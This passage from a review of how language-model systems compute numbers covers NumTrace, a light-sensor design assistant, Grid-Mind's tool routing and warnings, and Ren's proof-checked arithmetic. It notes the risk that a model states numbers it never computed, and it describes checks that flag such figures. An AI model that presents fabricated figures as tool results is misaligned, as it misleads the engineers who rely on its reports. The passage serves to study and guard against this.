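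Software can also calculate correctly from a wrong instruction. In *NumTrace*, the models chose the formula and the scale of each number, and a program did the arithmetic. One table of executives' deferred pay listed an amount of $542. Claude read the column as thousands of dollars, so the answer came out as "$0.54 million", a thousand times too high.

Developers also have to make sure that the model uses the code. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) describes an assistant for engineers who design light sensors. The assistant gets all its results by calling separate prediction software, so the paper states that it "cannot fabricate a numerical result". That is true only if something prevents the language model from writing a number without calling the software.

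In *Grid-Mind*, Shamseldein (2026) treats this as a risk that needs its own safeguards. Grid-Mind answers questions about connecting power plants and large consumers to an electricity grid. When a user asks how much power a location can take, a program runs the simulation before the language model answers. For other questions, the model chooses the tool, and the system adds a warning if the reply contains numbers that no tool appears to have produced. In Shamseldein's own test of 50 requests, DeepSeek-V3 chose the right tool 84% of the time.

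Ren offers the strictest version of calculation by code. In one example, the answer, 34, comes from four table values as (17 + 19) − (2 + 0). A proof checker, a program that accepts only valid logical steps, confirms that each value came from a recorded lookup and that the arithmetic is right. Anyone can rerun the check without the language model, but a person must first review how the system reads that table. This method covers the derived numbers that PCN leaves out. However, the proof doesn't by itself show that the sentence describes the 34 correctly.
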